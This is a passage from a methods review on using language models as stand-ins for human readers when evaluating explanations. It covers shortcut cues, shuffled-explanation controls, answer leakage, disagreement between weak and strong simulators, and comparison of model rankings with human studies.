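The researchers do not claim that simulators never use explanations. The gains were clearest on a difficult task, telling apart similar emotions such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators could rely less on what they already knew. Larger models, or models that reason before they answer, might also behave differently. People can bypass explanations too, as a property expert could in the house-price experiment, but researchers can choose participants who don't know the subject, whereas a language model has usually read about it already.

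A model can sometimes pass a test of an explanation without reading the explanation. Researchers use language models to describe what activates a particular feature inside a network, then check the description by asking another model whether marked words in a passage fit it. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that passages that activated the feature nearly always had the strongest activation in the middle. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle word was marked was right 97.9% of the time, giving equal weight to passages that activated the feature and passages that didn't. The language models, which were given the description, were right 83.8% of the time. Chen reconstructed all the marks from the testing program's code because the stored records don't show which words were marked. The language models may not have been using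 this shortcut, since they rarely followed the middle mark in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer, but a score on this test can't show that they read the description.

### Checks on a stand-in reader

The most basic check is to remove the explanation. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a model that predicts what people will decide about a text after reading an explanation. The model was right 71.0% of the time, compared with 60.8% for a version trained without explanations, so the explanations improved its predictions.

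One way to test whether an explanation's content matters is to give the stand-in an explanation that belongs to something else. This is a stronger check than removing the explanation, because any additional text might help. Chen did this with passages cut at random places, so that the strongest activation was no longer usually in the middle. One model's predictions of the activations had a correlation of 0.331 with the real ones when it read the right descriptions and 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled, so it must have been using their content. The fake method that only reveals the class names is a similar check for leaks.

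The answer can also leak if the stand-in sees an explanation of the case it has to predict. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, trained small networks to imitate a classifier, with and without highlighted words from each text. Highlighting pairs of phrases raised their scores by up to 7.9 points and was the best of three formats in nine of 12 comparisons. However, the networks also saw the highlights during the final test. The choice of words to highlight comes from the classifier's processing of that text, so it may well contain a clue to the answer, though Sun argues that highlights can't give the answer away because they add nothing to the text.

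The same explanation can also help one stand-in and mislead another. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five simulators, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, to test language models' explanations of their own unusual behaviour. The original explanations helped none of the simulators. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves better, the new explanations helped the weak simulators but misled the strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A researcher who used only a weak simulator would have concluded that the training worked.

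Even a stand-in that passes all these checks may not learn as people do, so researchers also have to compare it with people who have read the same explanations. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, did this with 14 language models and five earlier studies of people. They did not expect the models to get the same scores as people, only to put the explanations in the same order. Their argument is that two badly adjusted thermometers can still show which of two rooms is warmer. If people's average scores with two explanations are *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the model's scores are off by *e*₁ and *e*₂, the order is sure to stay the same when

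|*e*₁ − *e*₂| < |*h*₁ − *h*₂|.

One of the five studies taught people to make predictions about blood alcohol. Those who learned what would have changed the result later answered 63.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 61.4% for those who learned its causes and 59.0% for a control group. If a language model scored 10 points higher than people with the first kind of explanation and 11 points higher with the second, it would score 73.6% and 72.4% and still rank the two correctly. If it scored 13 points higher with the second, it would reach 74.4% and the order would be reversed. Language models are therefore least reliable as stand-ins for people when two explanations are about equally good, which is also when researchers most need a careful test.

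In another of the studies, 70 healthcare professionals used one of three kinds of explanation to improve a classifier. For 12 of the 14 language models, the ranking of the three kinds correlated positively with the human ranking, but only five of these correlations were clearly above zero. Half of all possible rankings of three explanations correlate positively with the human one, so a positive correlation for any single model is weak evidence that it agrees with people. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models alongside user tests, not instead of them.

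A comparison of language models with human participants should include explanations that failed to help people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites evidence that language models can produce significant results for up to 83% of effects that were not significant in people. A model whose results show a benefit for nearly every explanation could match all the successful human trials and still be useless for choosing between explanations.

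The circuit lessons would be a good test of this, because the planned comparisons found no benefit from either text. Researchers could give the same three versions to language models and see whether the results also show no difference. They would first have to disguise the problem, since any recent language model has already learned to halve the suspects. Kenny and colleagues had the same difficulty with blood alcohol, because the models had probably learned the formula, so they replaced it with invented data and meaningless names.
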